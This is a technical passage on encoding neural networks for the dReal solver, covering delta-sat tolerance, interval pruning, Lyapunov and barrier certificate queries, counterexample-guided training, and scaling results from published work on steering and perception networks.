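- Layer 2: 5 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.006
- Layer 3: 5 × 0.006 + 0.001 = 0.031
- Output: 5 × 0.031 + 0.001 = 0.156
- Property, whose inequality dReal may relax by another 0.001: 0.157

A delta-sat answer then means only that, somewhere in the box, the property either fails or holds by less than about 0.157. With the substituted encoding, this bound would be 0.001. With sigmoid layers of the same norm, the 0.157 drops to 0.021 because the smaller slope reduces the error in each layer. The 0.157 and 0.021 figures are worst cases, which assume that every neuron operates where its activation is steepest and that all errors add up in the same direction.

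The two-neuron network shows the effect on an actual answer. Let δ = 0.01. The true maximum of y is 1.523.

| Form of the query | Total slack | Highest threshold that allows delta-sat |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 0.01 | 1.533 |
| Variables h1 and h2 | 0.03 | 1.553 |
| Variables h1, h2 and y | 0.04 | 1.563 |

For the query y ≥ 1.56, dReal must return unsat in the substituted encoding, because the output cannot reach even the relaxed threshold of 1.55. With variables for h1, h2 and y, the definition permits delta-sat, because at (0, 1) the solver may set h1 to 0.7716, h2 to −0.7716 and y to 1.553. If the output has no variable and the condition is h1 − h2 ≥ 1.56, unsat is again the only correct answer, but lowering the query's threshold to 1.55 makes delta-sat possible in this encoding too.

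The condition y ≥ 1.56 bounds only the output variable, so dReal may apply it directly to the box, where δ does not relax it. In that case the slack is 0.03 and dReal has to return unsat. Substituting the expression for y into the property avoids this uncertainty and saves an equation.

A smaller δ reduces the accumulated slack. In the three-layer example, keeping the total slack to 0.001 requires δ ≈ 0.0000064. A script can also tighten selected equations by scaling them. If it writes 100·h = 100·act(z), a tolerance of δ lets h deviate from act(z) by only δ/100. Scaling is most useful in the first layers, because their errors pass through the most weights.

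Equations also delay the point at which dReal can return delta-sat. dReal stops splitting a box once every constraint is either proved on it or has an interval no wider than δ. An inequality can hold throughout a fairly large box. With y ≥ 1.5 in the substituted encoding, the box with x1 in [0, 0.017] and x2 in [0.983, 1] qualifies. An equation such as h1 = tanh(x1 + x2) can't hold throughout a box whose inputs vary independently, so dReal must shrink the box until the equation's interval is narrow enough. At the default δ of 0.001, this requires input ranges of about 0.0012 or less, about a fourteenth as wide as those in the previous box. In dReal's example with sin(x) + cos(y) = z, the printed intervals for x, y and z give the equation a range of width 0.00088, just below the tolerance.

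If a property holds by a wide margin, the extra slack may have no effect, because the search discards every box before it reaches such widths. The slack matters when the margin is small or the query has real violations.

### What pruning can infer from the output

dReal's pruning routine for a single constraint is Ibex's forward/backward contractor. The forward pass computes an interval for each part of the expression, starting from the variables. The backward pass starts from the required result and works down to the variables again.

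In the two-neuron network, both encodings allow the same backward inferences from h1 − h2 ≥ 1.6, and these inferences empty the box without a split. Each neuron occurs only once in the formula, so it does not matter whether the intermediate interval belongs to a variable or a subexpression.

The encodings diverge when a neuron feeds several others. Consider a network with one neuron in its first hidden layer and two in its second:

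- h = tanh(x1 + x2)
- y = tanh(2h) − tanh(h)

The inputs again range over [−1, 1]. The output never exceeds about 0.30, and the violation query is y ≥ 0.8.

When h is kept as a variable, the first round of pruning starts from h in [−0.964, 0.964]. Since tanh(h) is at least −0.746, tanh(2h) must be at least 0.054, which gives h ≥ 0.027. Since tanh(2h) is at most 0.959, tanh(h) must be at most 0.159, which gives h ≤ 0.160. dReal stores the intersection, [0.027, 0.160], as the new range of h. In the second round, y can be at most tanh(0.320) − tanh(0.027) ≈ 0.283, so the box is empty and the search ends without a split.

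In the substituted encoding, the expression tanh(x1 + x2) occurs twice. The backward pass infers a lower limit for one copy and an upper limit for the other. The lower limit implies x1 + x2 ≥ 0.027, which raises the lower bound of each input only to −0.973. The upper limit implies x1 + x2 ≤ 0.161, which doesn't narrow either input. The next forward pass computes both copies from these almost unchanged input ranges and loses the narrow range for h. The search then has to split, and would need 29 splits if it used only interval evaluation and halved x1 and x2 in turn.

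The difference between the two encodings is much larger with more inputs. Suppose x1 + x2 is replaced by the sum of 100 inputs divided by 50, so that the pre-activation still ranges over [−2, 2]. The calculation with a variable for h stays the same and needs no split. In the substituted encoding, halving one input's interval narrows the pre-activation's range by only 0.02. Interval evaluation could not discard any box before the 99th split along its branch, so it would need at least 2^99 boxes. Backward pruning would help little until many of the input intervals had been halved.

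Sharing the two copies in memory would only partly solve this. The solver could combine both limits on h during one backward pass, but it could not keep the result because the box has no side for h. The network above was chosen to favor neuron variables, and the gain in a trained network may be much smaller. The mechanism still applies to any network with two or more hidden layers, because such a network contains neurons with several successors.

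dReal also uses Ibex's polytope contractor if the user adds the `--polytope` option. Unlike the forward/backward contractor, which takes a single formula, the polytope contractor takes several together, so it may be able to exploit relations between neurons, like the cancellation of x1 between the two lines above. Neuron variables should suit this contractor because the weighted sums between layers are then already linear and only the activations need approximation. dReal's documentation doesn't specify how tight the approximation is, so the option is worth trying with each encoding.

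### Evidence from iSAT

An experiment by Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, is relevant to part of this choice. They wrote the sigmoid in three ways for iSAT, a solver that, like dReal, combines logical search with interval constraint propagation.

The composed version builds the sigmoid from elementary operations. iSAT has no division, so h = σ(x) becomes 1 = h·(1 + e^(−x)), and iSAT propagates intervals through each operation, using auxiliary variables for the intermediate results. The dedicated version adds a single new propagator to iSAT's code, which applies the sigmoid to the bounds of x and the inverse sigmoid to the bounds of h, rounding outward. The third version replaces the curve with interval boxes of width 0.5 between −8 and 8, with one logical condition for each box.

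Grundt and colleagues trained 16 networks for a simplified train control system. Each network has three inputs (the train's speed and two track positions), two outputs that indicate whether to apply the emergency brakes, and two to five hidden layers of 12, 25, 50 or 100 neurons. The largest has 500 hidden neurons. They also trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. Every solver run had a four-hour limit.

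| Sigmoid | Train control, runs finished (of 64) | Total time for these runs | Harder braking property, proved (of 16 networks) | Digit queries, proved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 4.87 days | 6 | 119 |
| Composed | 32 | 5.74 days | 2 | 118 |
| Interval boxes | 26 | 7.14 days | not tested | not tested |

The 64 runs combine the 16 networks with four sets of input conditions, and each timeout counts as four hours. Some of these queries have solutions, so a finished run is not always a proof. The harder property is that the network always advises braking when the trains are closer than the safety distance of 400 meters and the speed is between 20 and 80 meters per second. With the composed sigmoid, iSAT proved this property for the networks with two and five layers of 12 neurons. With the dedicated sigmoid, it also proved it for the networks with two layers of 50, two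 layers of 100, three layers of 12 and four layers of 50.

Grundt and colleagues found almost no difference between the two sigmoids on the digit networks. They took 20 images, allowed each pixel to change by 1 percent of its range, and asked for each of the nine wrong digits whether its score could reach that of the right one. About two thirds of these queries timed out with either sigmoid, and run times were nearly equal apart from a few outliers. They conclude that a dedicated propagator can help, but is worth the programming effort only for an activation function that occurs often.

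The results apply only partly to dReal. The experiment compares ways to write one neuron and leaves the rest of the network's encoding unchanged, so it does not test substituting neurons against keeping them as variables. The composed sigmoid is the closest comparison, because it gives iSAT auxiliary variables to split on. Grundt and colleagues could not tell whether these extra splits sometimes help, and none of the splitting heuristics they tried was clearly best. The evidence for the advantage on the train networks is four additional proofs, with one trained network for each architecture.

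dReal's class list includes an expression type for tanh and one for exp, but none for the sigmoid. If a single operation takes less work to propagate than a chain of several, as it did on the train networks, then the built-in tanh is preferable to tanh built from exp, and a sigmoid written with tanh may be preferable to one written with exp. The poor results with interval boxes also suggest that replacing a smooth activation with a table of cases to simplify the formula can make it harder to solve. Under one of the four sets of conditions, iSAT could prove the braking property for two networks with either exact sigmoid encoding and for none with the boxes. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many logical conditions are the cause, but did not test this.

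They also found that the arrangement of a long sum affects the run time. iSAT originally parsed a sum into an unbalanced tree, and preprocessing time grew exponentially with the number of terms in their test formula. Changing iSAT to build balanced trees sped up both preprocessing and solving, although sums with more than 4,096 terms still needed more than 16 gigabytes of memory. dReal may not have this problem, because its class list describes a sum as one object that holds all its terms, but converting the sum to Ibex's format could turn it into a tree, which might be unbalanced.

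### Variables for some layers only

A script can also combine the two methods by declaring variables for one layer, substituting the earlier layers into that layer's equations, and substituting the later layers into the property. The table gives the size and worst-case slack of each choice for three tanh layers of 64 neurons, again with all norms equal to 5 and δ = 0.001. The output has no variable unless stated otherwise.

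| Layers with variables | Hidden variables | Activations written out | Slack at the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 266,304 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 64 | 266,304 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 64 | 4,224 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 64 | 4,224 | 0.126 |
| 1 and 2 | 128 | 192 | 0.151 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 192 | 192 | 0.156 |
| 1, 2 and 3, plus the output | 192 | 192 | 0.157 |

With a single output, each neuron in the last hidden layer occurs only once in the formula, so giving it a variable does not make the formula shorter. Substituting the last layer removes 64 variables and 64 equations without lengthening the formula. Variables do shorten the formula when a property mentions these neurons several times, for example through more than one output.

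If only one hidden layer is kept as variables, the second is a better choice than the first. Both choices give 4,224 activations, but errors in layer 1 pass through one more weight matrix, which makes them about five times larger at the property. However, each of the second layer's equations contains all 64 first-layer activations, so the solver has more to compute per equation.

An encoding should nearly always substitute the linear parts of the network and combine like terms. Suppose two classes have the scores 3h and 2h, and h lies in [−1, 1]. If each score has its own variable, interval arithmetic gives their difference the range [−5, 5]. If the script subtracts the weights first, the difference is h, which ranges over [−1, 1]. For a classifier, this means subtracting one row of the last weight matrix from another before writing the condition z_j − z_c ≥ 0. This also removes two equations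 and their slack.

Networks with a narrow layer gain the most from a mixed encoding. With hidden layers of 64, 4 and 64 neurons, full substitution produces a formula with 16,704 activations, while keeping every neuron as a variable adds 132 dimensions to the search box. Keeping only the four middle neurons as variables reduces the formula to 324 activations. Any constraint the output places on the first layer must pass through those four neurons, so their intervals are also the best place for dReal to store what it infers.

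## Encoding conditions that contain the network's derivative

The queries so far ask what a network outputs for a single input. In control, the question is usually about motion over time: whether a car that starts near its path ever leaves the road, or whether a pendulum that a motor holds upright returns to upright after a push. The state x of such a system follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where u is the controller's command. The motion never ends, so no query can check it moment by moment. A certificate function reduces the question to conditions on single states. A barrier certificate B proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state. A Lyapunov function V proves that it settles at an equilibrium, a state in which it can rest. Both proofs depend on the rate at which the function changes along the motion:

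V̇(x) = ∂V/∂x1·f1(x, u) + … + ∂V/∂xn·fn(x, u)

### The network as controller or as certificate

A network can appear in this formula in two places. If it is the controller, u = π(x), its output appears inside f. With a polynomial certificate such as V = x1² + x2², the rate V̇ is 2·x1·f1(x, π(x)) + 2·x2·f2(x, π(x)). This contains no derivative of the network, so the methods for encoding the network's output apply unchanged.

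If the network is itself the certificate, the formula must also include the network's partial derivatives. This restricts the choice of activation function more than for a controller, which only has to be continuous. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trains tanh networks as Lyapunov functions and rules out ReLU because its slope jumps at 0.

In the conditions below, D is the region of states under study and the equilibrium is at the origin. A Lyapunov function must also satisfy V(0) = 0.

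| Condition | Violation query |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov: V(x) > 0 away from the origin | x in D, x ≠ 0, V(x) ≤ 0 |
| Lyapunov: V̇(x) < 0 away from the origin | x in D, x ≠ 0, V̇(x) ≥ 0 |
| Barrier: B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial states | x initial, B(x) > 0 |
| Barrier: B(x) > 0 on the unsafe states | x unsafe, B(x) ≤ 0 |
| Barrier: Ḃ(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0 | x in D, B(x) = 0, Ḃ(x) ≥ 0 |

A trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one would have to cross B = 0 while B is not falling, and the last condition rules this out. The argument holds only inside D, so the edge of D should also count as unsafe.

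A valid Lyapunov function on D doesn't guarantee that every trajectory starting in D converges to the equilibrium, because a trajectory may leave D first. Chang and colleagues therefore claim convergence only for a level set, V(x) ≤ β, that lies inside D. If D is a box, checking this takes one more query for each face, with the constraints that x is on the face and V(x) ≤ β.

dReal relaxes the equation B(x) = 0 to |B(x)| ≤ δ and the constraint on the derivative to Ḃ(x) ≥ −δ. Unsat is the only correct answer if Ḃ(x) < −δ throughout this band. Multiplying B by 100 in the query file keeps the certificate valid, narrows the band to |B(x)| ≤ δ/100 in terms of the original B, and makes the derivative 100 times larger.

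Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) avoid the equation B(x) = 0 in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They use the opposite sign convention, with B ≥ 0 on the safe side, and require Ḃ(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 everywhere on that side, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may therefore decrease inside the safe region, but the maximum allowed rate of decrease shrinks to 0 as B approaches 0. Their experiments use α(B) = B, so for a system without a control input, the query for a violation is B ≥ 0 and Ḃ + B < 0. This query has no equation to relax, but it must be checked over a region instead of a surface.

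The condition also requires that at each state some permitted command u satisfy it, so a violation requires every permitted u to fail. In these systems u enters linearly and each of its m components has fixed limits, so the best command is always at a corner of the permitted box. A script can therefore encode a violation by writing the negated inequality once for each of the 2^m corners and joining the copies with "and". Disturbances such as wind are easier to encode. One bad disturbance is enough for a violation, so the script declares the disturbance as another bounded variable.

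In discrete time, where f gives the next state, the decrease condition is V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0. This condition needs no gradient, but it contains the network twice, once with input f(x) and once with input x.

### The gradient of a tanh network

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

V(x) = c + Σ_j v_j·h_j, with h_j = tanh(z_j) and z_j = b_j + Σ_i W_ji·x_i

The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), so h_j changes with z_j at the rate 1 − h_j². The pre-activation z_j changes with x_i at the rate W_ji. The chain rule multiplies the rates and adds up the neurons:

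∂V/∂x_i = Σ_j v_j·(1 − h_j²)·W_ji

This contains m tanh terms, as many as V itself. Now add a second hidden layer, g_k = tanh(c_k + Σ_j U_kj·h_j), and let the output be a weighted sum of the g_k. A change in x_i reaches g_k through every neuron of the first layer, and the derivative becomes

∂V/∂x_i = Σ_k v_k·(1 − g_k²)·Σ_j U_kj·(1 − h_j²)·W_ji

Vertovec and colleagues write the network's gradient as a product of one matrix per layer. Each matrix is that layer's weight matrix with its rows multiplied by the activation slopes.

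With two layers of width 64 and no sharing of subexpressions, each g_k contains 65 tanh terms, its own and the 64 from the first layer. The inner sum contains another 64. One partial derivative therefore has 64·(65 + 64) = 8,256 tanh terms, about twice as many as V. A system with six state variables needs six partial derivatives, which together have 49,536 tanh terms.

Moving the dynamics inside the sums avoids the factor of six. Let s_j = Σ_i W_ji·f_i(x, u), which is the rate at which z_j changes along the motion. Then

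V̇ = Σ_k v_k·(1 − g_k²)·Σ_j U_kj·(1 − h_j²)·s_j

has 8,256 tanh terms for any number of states, apart from those in f. The drawback is that each s_j now appears 64 times and brings a copy of the dynamics with it, including the controller if that is a network. This form suits short dynamics, or a file that gives u its own variable.

The neuron-variable encoding shortens the formula much more. Once h_j and g_k are variables, the gradient is a polynomial in them, so the file needs 128 tanh terms for V and all its derivatives together. However, the accumulated tolerance also enters the gradient. If h_j is off by e, then 1 − h_j² can be off by about 2e, and the weights of the other layers multiply this error.

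**Writing the slope.** The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which has the same weakness as the textbook formula for tanh: its variable occurs more than once. If σ lies in [0.2, 0.8], so does 1 − σ, and their product evaluates to [0.04, 0.64]. Completing the square gives the equal expression

1/4 − (σ − 1/2)²

in which σ occurs once. Here σ − 1/2 lies in [−0.3, 0.3], its square in [0, 0.09], and the result is the exact range, [0.16, 0.25]. The script should write the square as a power. If the solver treats it as a product of two separate factors, it gets [−0.09, 0.09] for the square and 0.34 for the upper end.

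For tanh, writing the derivative as 1 − h² already gives tight bounds. With h in [−0.6, 0.6], it gives [0.64, 1], whereas the factored form (1 − h)(1 + h) gives [0.16, 2.56]. These errors multiply in a gradient. Across two layers with this range, the factored form overstates the product of the two slopes by a factor of up to 2.56² ≈ 6.6.

The bounds on V̇ stay loose even with good slope formulas, because the slopes, the neurons inside them and the dynamics all depend on the same few state variables. Wei and colleagues give this as a reason to bound second and third derivatives in their own verifier. They argue that Lyapunov conditions are nonlinear and that bounds using only function values, as dReal's do, are typically too wide.

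### Excluding a ball around the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V = 0 and V̇ = 0, so the violation query has a solution there for every candidate Lyapunov function, valid or not. Adding x ≠ 0 to the formula does not help, because V and V̇ are still within δ of zero at all nearby points. The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball of radius √ε by adding the constraint x1² + … + xn² ≥ ε.

A system with one state variable shows the effect. Let ẋ = x + u. Without control, the state runs away from 0. The controller is a single neuron, u = −2·tanh(x), and the certificate is a network with two neurons and a constant that makes V(0) = 0:

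V(x) = tanh(x − 1) − tanh(x + 1) + 2·tanh(1)

The complete query for x in [−1, 1], with a ball of radius 0.1 removed, is:

```
(set-logic QF_NRA)

(declare-fun x () Real)
(assert (<= (- 1.0) x))
(assert (<= x 1.0))
(assert (>= (^ x 2) 0.01))

(define-fun act ((z Real)) Real
  (- 1.0 (/ 2.0 (+ (exp (* 2.0 z)) 1.0))))
(define-fun slope ((z Real)) Real
  (- 1.0 (^ (act z) 2)))

(assert (or
  (<= (+ (- (act (- x 1.0)) (act (+ x 1.0)))
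         (* 2.0 (act 1.0))) 0.0)
  (>= (* (- (slope (- x 1.0)) (slope (+ x 1.0)))
         (- x (* 2.0 (act x)))) 0.0)))

(check-sat)
(exit)
```

The two alternatives are V ≤ 0 and V̇ ≥ 0, where V̇ is the dot product of the gradient of V and the controlled dynamics. The formula therefore includes the certificate's output and its derivatives, but only the controller's output.

With δ = 0.001, the relaxed constraint is x² ≥ 0.009. At all such points V is at least 0.0057 and V̇ is at most −0.0114, so unsat is the only correct answer. With δ = 0.01, the relaxed constraint is x² ≥ 0, which includes the origin again, so delta-sat is a correct answer whatever V is. In general, if V behaves like a·‖x‖² and V̇ like −c·‖x‖² near the origin, ε must exceed both δ·(1 + 1/a) and δ·(1 + 1/c) to rule out delta-sat. In the example a ≈ 0.64 and c ≈ 1.28, so at δ = 0.001 the smallest usable radius is about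 0.05.

Chang and colleagues recommend a δ much smaller than ε for this reason. They trained with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01 and rechecked the results with an ε of 0.04 or 0.01. If ε = 0.25 is read literally, it removes a ball of radius 0.5, which is the entire verified domain of one of their examples, a two-link balancing robot. Only the recheck would then verify anything about that robot. For this robot and a hovering aircraft, they also relaxed the Lyapunov conditions slightly after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. An unsat answer for those two systems therefore proves only the relaxed conditions.

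V may rise inside the excluded ball, so the proof doesn't establish that the state converges to the equilibrium, or even that it stays in the ball. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) states that every trajectory eventually enters the ball and remains there. The analysis by Wei and colleagues guarantees only that the state ends up within some distance of the origin, which can be larger than the ball's radius.

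If V = x1² + 25·x2² and the ball has radius 0.1, the maximum of V in the ball is 0.25, reached at (0, 0.1). A trajectory may leave the ball there. Because V must decrease outside the ball, the state then stays in the region V ≤ 0.25, but this region extends to x1 = ±0.5. The state is therefore guaranteed only to stay within 0.5 of the origin, which is five times the ball's radius. The user should compute this distance from V and check that the region lies inside D.

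A separate argument can cover the remaining region. Near an equilibrium the dynamics are almost linear, and standard methods find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part. If the neighborhood where this function is proven to guarantee convergence contains the whole region in which the state ends up, the two proofs together show that the state converges to the equilibrium.

Barrier certificates don't usually need an excluded ball, because their derivative condition applies only where B = 0 and the equilibrium normally lies well inside the safe region.

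### Returning counterexamples to training

A network trained on sampled states usually violates a condition somewhere between the samples. dReal can find a state where this happens, and training can then correct the violation. The two steps repeat until dReal returns unsat, a procedure called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

Neural Lyapunov Control, by Chang and colleagues, trains V and the controller together. For each sampled state, the loss adds max(0, −V) and max(0, V̇), the amounts by which the state violates the two inequalities. It also includes V(0)², which pulls V(0) towards 0. The controller starts from a standard linear design for the linearized system, because random starting values rarely lead to a good controller. After training, the script uses a single formula to ask dReal whether any x outside the ball has V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0. If dReal returns delta-sat, the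 script adds the counterexamples to the samples and resumes training.

The *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* prints the resulting functions. All have the form

V = tanh(W2·tanh(W1·x + B1) + B2)

which is one hidden layer followed by a tanh on the output. The printed controllers are linear. By the chain rule, the gradient is the one-layer formula multiplied by 1 − V². This factor is always positive and does not affect the sign of V̇, and V is positive exactly when the expression inside the outer tanh is. A script could therefore leave out the output tanh. For the pendulum's six hidden neurons, this cuts each partial derivative from 13 tanh terms to 6.

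The formula doesn't check that V(0) = 0, and the loss only encourages it. The weights printed for the pendulum give V(0) ≈ 0.21. When V(0) isn't zero, an unsat answer to V(x) ≤ 0 doesn't prove that V is lowest at the origin. The derivative condition still forces states in a suitable level set into the ball, since V can't decrease forever there. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by using V(x) − V(0) as the certificate, as do Wei and colleagues.

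*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a tool that runs the loop for Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and several combined properties, with dReal, Z3 or cvc5 as the solver. The user supplies the dynamics twice, as a function on PyTorch tensors for training and as a symbolic function for the solver. The proof uses only the symbolic version. If the tool also learns a controller, it inserts the controller into the dynamics and then certifies the closed-loop system.

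For a candidate Lyapunov function V, Fossil builds separate formulas for V ≤ 0 and V̇ ≥ 0 within the domain, instead of one disjunction. To obtain V(0) = 0, Edwards and colleagues omit all biases and choose activations that are 0 at 0. A bias-free network that uses only tanh would not work, because it satisfies V(−x) = −V(x) and so can't be positive at both x and −x. A last layer that squares its inputs solves this. One of their sample configurations combines a sigmoid layer with a square layer, which does not guarantee V(0) = 0 because the standard sigmoid is 1/2 at 0.

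The same configuration selects dReal and excludes a ball of radius 0.01 around the origin. If the file encodes this as ‖x‖² ≥ 0.0001, dReal's default δ of 0.001 weakens the constraint enough that the origin satisfies it. Excluding a ball this small requires a δ well below 0.0001.

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) describes two components that connect training and the solver. The translator turns the trained network into symbolic expressions for C and Ċ. Training often leaves coefficients around 10⁻⁸, which can slow the solver. A script can safely round these coefficients in a certificate before verification, because the certificate never runs on the device and the rounded function can itself be the certificate. The consolidator passes counterexamples from the solver back to training. One counterexample gives training little information, so the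 consolidator adds random points around it. It also follows the gradient from the counterexample towards states with a larger violation.

Because of its tolerance δ, dReal may return a spurious counterexample, a state that doesn't violate the conditions being checked. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes that this only adds a point to the training set and leaves the method correct. However, it can keep the loop of training and checking from ending. If V̇ is −0.0005 at the returned state and δ is 0.001, the loss there is zero, so training on that state doesn't change the network, and dReal may return it again. A margin in the loss helps. Huang and colleagues penalize every sample at which V̇ is above a small negative number. If the margin is larger than δ, training continues to push V̇ down at such a state. The loop still isn't guaranteed to end, and Fossil stops after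 ten rounds by default.

dReal need not find every counterexample. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses projected gradient descent during training, a numerical search for the states with the worst violation, because SMT solvers are expensive in this role. A failed numerical search proves nothing, so a solver or another sound verifier must still check the final network. This division of labor reserves dReal for candidates that have already survived a cheaper search.

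## Sizes reached when only the network's output enters the formula

Work on verifying sigmoid networks with solvers of this kind began in 2010, with a network of three hidden neurons. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella trained the network to predict one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. Every position in the training data lay within ±0.35 meters, and they used HySAT, the predecessor of iSAT, to try to prove that no allowed combination of angles could produce a prediction far outside that range.

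Pulina and Tacchella covered the sigmoid with a staircase of boxes of width p, and HySAT worked on the boxes instead of the curve. Whenever HySAT found a violation that the real network did not have, they divided p by 1.1 and tried again. Starting from p = 0.5, they proved in 11 rounds and about 6 seconds that the output stays within ±0.575 meters. For ±0.55 meters, they found a real violation.

Solving time increased sharply as the staircase became finer. For the easier range of ±0.65 meters, HySAT took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Reducing p adds boxes along the whole curve, even where the property holds by a wide margin.

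### A steering controller with up to 1,000 neurons

Eight years later, Tuncali and colleagues used dReal on networks with only two inputs and one hidden layer of up to 1,000 tanh neurons.

The network steers a car that moves at constant speed V along a straight path. Its inputs are the car's distance d from the path and the angle θ between the car's direction and the path. Its output u is the turn rate. A network with N hidden neurons has 4N + 1 weights and biases. The equations of motion simplify to

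ḋ = V·sin θ and θ̇ = −u(d, θ)

The certificate is a quadratic function W, and the barrier is one of its level sets. If W = a·d² + 2b·d·θ + c·θ², its rate of change along the motion is

Ẇ = 2(a·d + b·θ)·V·sin θ − 2(b·d + c·θ)·u(d, θ)

As with any polynomial certificate, no derivative of the network appears.

The car starts with |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16, and a state is unsafe if |d| exceeds 5 or |θ| exceeds a limit just below π/2. In the main query, dReal searches for a state between these two rectangles where Ẇ ≥ −10⁻⁶. The query does not need to exclude a ball around the equilibrium at d = θ = 0, because the equilibrium lies inside the starting rectangle. Two further queries, which do not contain the network, check that a level set of W separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.

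A linear program proposes W from simulated trajectories, and dReal checks it. If dReal returns a counterexample, the script simulates the car from that state, adds the trajectory to the data and solves the linear program again. Tuncali and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times for each width, with different random seeds for the initial simulations. The table shows the averages over these runs and the query time per neuron.

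| Hidden neurons | Rounds | Time per query (s) | Query time per neuron (s) | Whole procedure (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 0.43 | 55 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.13 | 32 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 0.13 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 0.10 | 49 |
| 70 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 0.22 | 122 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 43 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.05 | 43 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 0.04 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 1.27 | 746 |
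| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 0.76 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 0.03 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 0.05 | 153 |

Tuncali and colleagues mention no timeouts or memory failures. With 1,000 neurons, the main query took only about a third of the total time.

### Why 300 neurons took longer than 1,000

Tuncali and colleagues write the query over the two state variables alone, as in the substituted encoding, so each hidden neuron adds only one tanh and three weights to the computation for each box. If the number of boxes stayed the same, query time would grow roughly in proportion to width. The query takes 12 times as long with 1,000 neurons as with 100, which is consistent with this.

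The results for 300 and 500 neurons do not fit the pattern. The query time per neuron was about 46 times as high with 300 neurons as with 700. If the time per box is proportional to the number of neurons, dReal processed about 46 times as many boxes for the 300-neuron network.

How many boxes the search needs depends partly on the sizes of the weights. Let v_j be the weight from hidden neuron j to the output, and W_j1 and W_j2 its two input weights. For a small box with sides of width w, interval arithmetic bounds the sum entering the output neuron by an interval of width at most w·S, where

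S = Σ_j |v_j|·(|W_j1| + |W_j2|)

Two neurons may nearly cancel each other in the network and still both contribute fully to S. Suppose a network with 300 neurons has S = 100 and one with 1,000 neurons has S = 10. For equally tight bounds, the smaller network may need boxes a tenth as wide in both directions, and so 100 times as many. Each box would take 0.3 times as long, so the whole query would take 30 times as long. The training procedure penalized path errors and strong steering but not large weights, so S could differ widely between the trained networks. Tuncali and colleagues do not report the weights, so it is unknown whether it did.

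How hard the check is also depends on how far Ẇ stays from zero. The 30 seeds change the simulations and therefore the candidate W. If Ẇ comes close to zero somewhere for one candidate, dReal needs very small boxes there, but another candidate for the same network may be easy to check.

A few slow runs could also explain the high averages. If 29 queries took 12 seconds each and one took about three hours, the average would be 379.8 seconds. Tuncali and colleagues attribute the slow cases to dReal's search heuristics, which they describe as generally fast but occasionally poor. They report only averages, so it isn't clear whether most or only a few of the runs at 300 and 500 neurons were slow.

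The averages also combine proofs with counterexamples. An average of 1.7 rounds over 30 successful runs means about 51 queries, of which 30 were proofs and about 21 returned counterexamples. With 700 and 1,000 neurons, the average of 1.0 means that dReal accepted almost every candidate on the first attempt. The 19.1 and 50.4 seconds are therefore almost entirely proof times, so they are more useful for estimating how long a similar proof would take.

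### What changes with more inputs or more layers

The result for 1,000 neurons does not show that dReal can handle every network of that size, because in the worst case its search grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a query requires dReal to divide each input range into 100 parts. Two inputs give 10,000 boxes, and a 50-second query would spend 5 milliseconds on each. Six inputs give 10¹² boxes, which would take about 160 years at the same speed. dReal discards many large boxes without dividing them, so a real search can be far smaller than this grid.

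Depth makes the substituted formula longer and widens the bounds from layer to layer. If the 1,000 neurons formed two layers of 500, the formula would contain 250,500 activations when written out in full. Giving the first layer its own variables would reduce this to 1,000 but add 500 dimensions to the search box. If another layer's weights make the bounds five times wider, dReal may need boxes a fifth as wide along each input, and therefore 25 times as many boxes for two inputs and 15,625 times as many for six.

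The iSAT proofs by Grundt and colleagues show that this kind of solver can sometimes handle two hidden layers, but the car's 1,000-neuron network gives little information about such cases.

The task was also simple enough that ten neurons could steer the car, so a network with 1,000 may compute a similarly simple function. Tuncali and colleagues caution that they had not tried the method on real-world designs and so had not yet faced the scaling problems these would bring.

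### Perception networks behind an image generator

Serrano and colleagues gave dReal a deeper formula. Their perception network uses a 16 × 16 black-and-white image to estimate a car's distance from a lane marker. A query over all such images would have 256 input variables, and most of the images would not look like roads. They therefore trained a second network, the decoder, to generate the image from the car's distance d and its yaw angle, the angle between the car and the marker. The query joins the two networks, so it has only two inputs.

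The decoder has two layers of 64 ReLU neurons each, followed by a sigmoid layer that outputs the 256 pixels. The perception network averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, passes the 64 averages to 64 tanh neurons and combines their outputs linearly. The joint formula contains 128 ReLU, 256 sigmoid and 64 tanh activations, for a total of 448.

The sizes of the decoder's last layer imply that each 2 × 2 block of pixels depends on one ReLU neuron. The averaging step uses the same blocks, so the image stage mixes no information between neurons, and the network is simpler than its depth suggests. Even so, the substituted formula would contain about 1.08 million activations if written out in full. Serrano and colleagues converted the networks for dReal with their own C++ library but do not say whether hidden neurons became variables.

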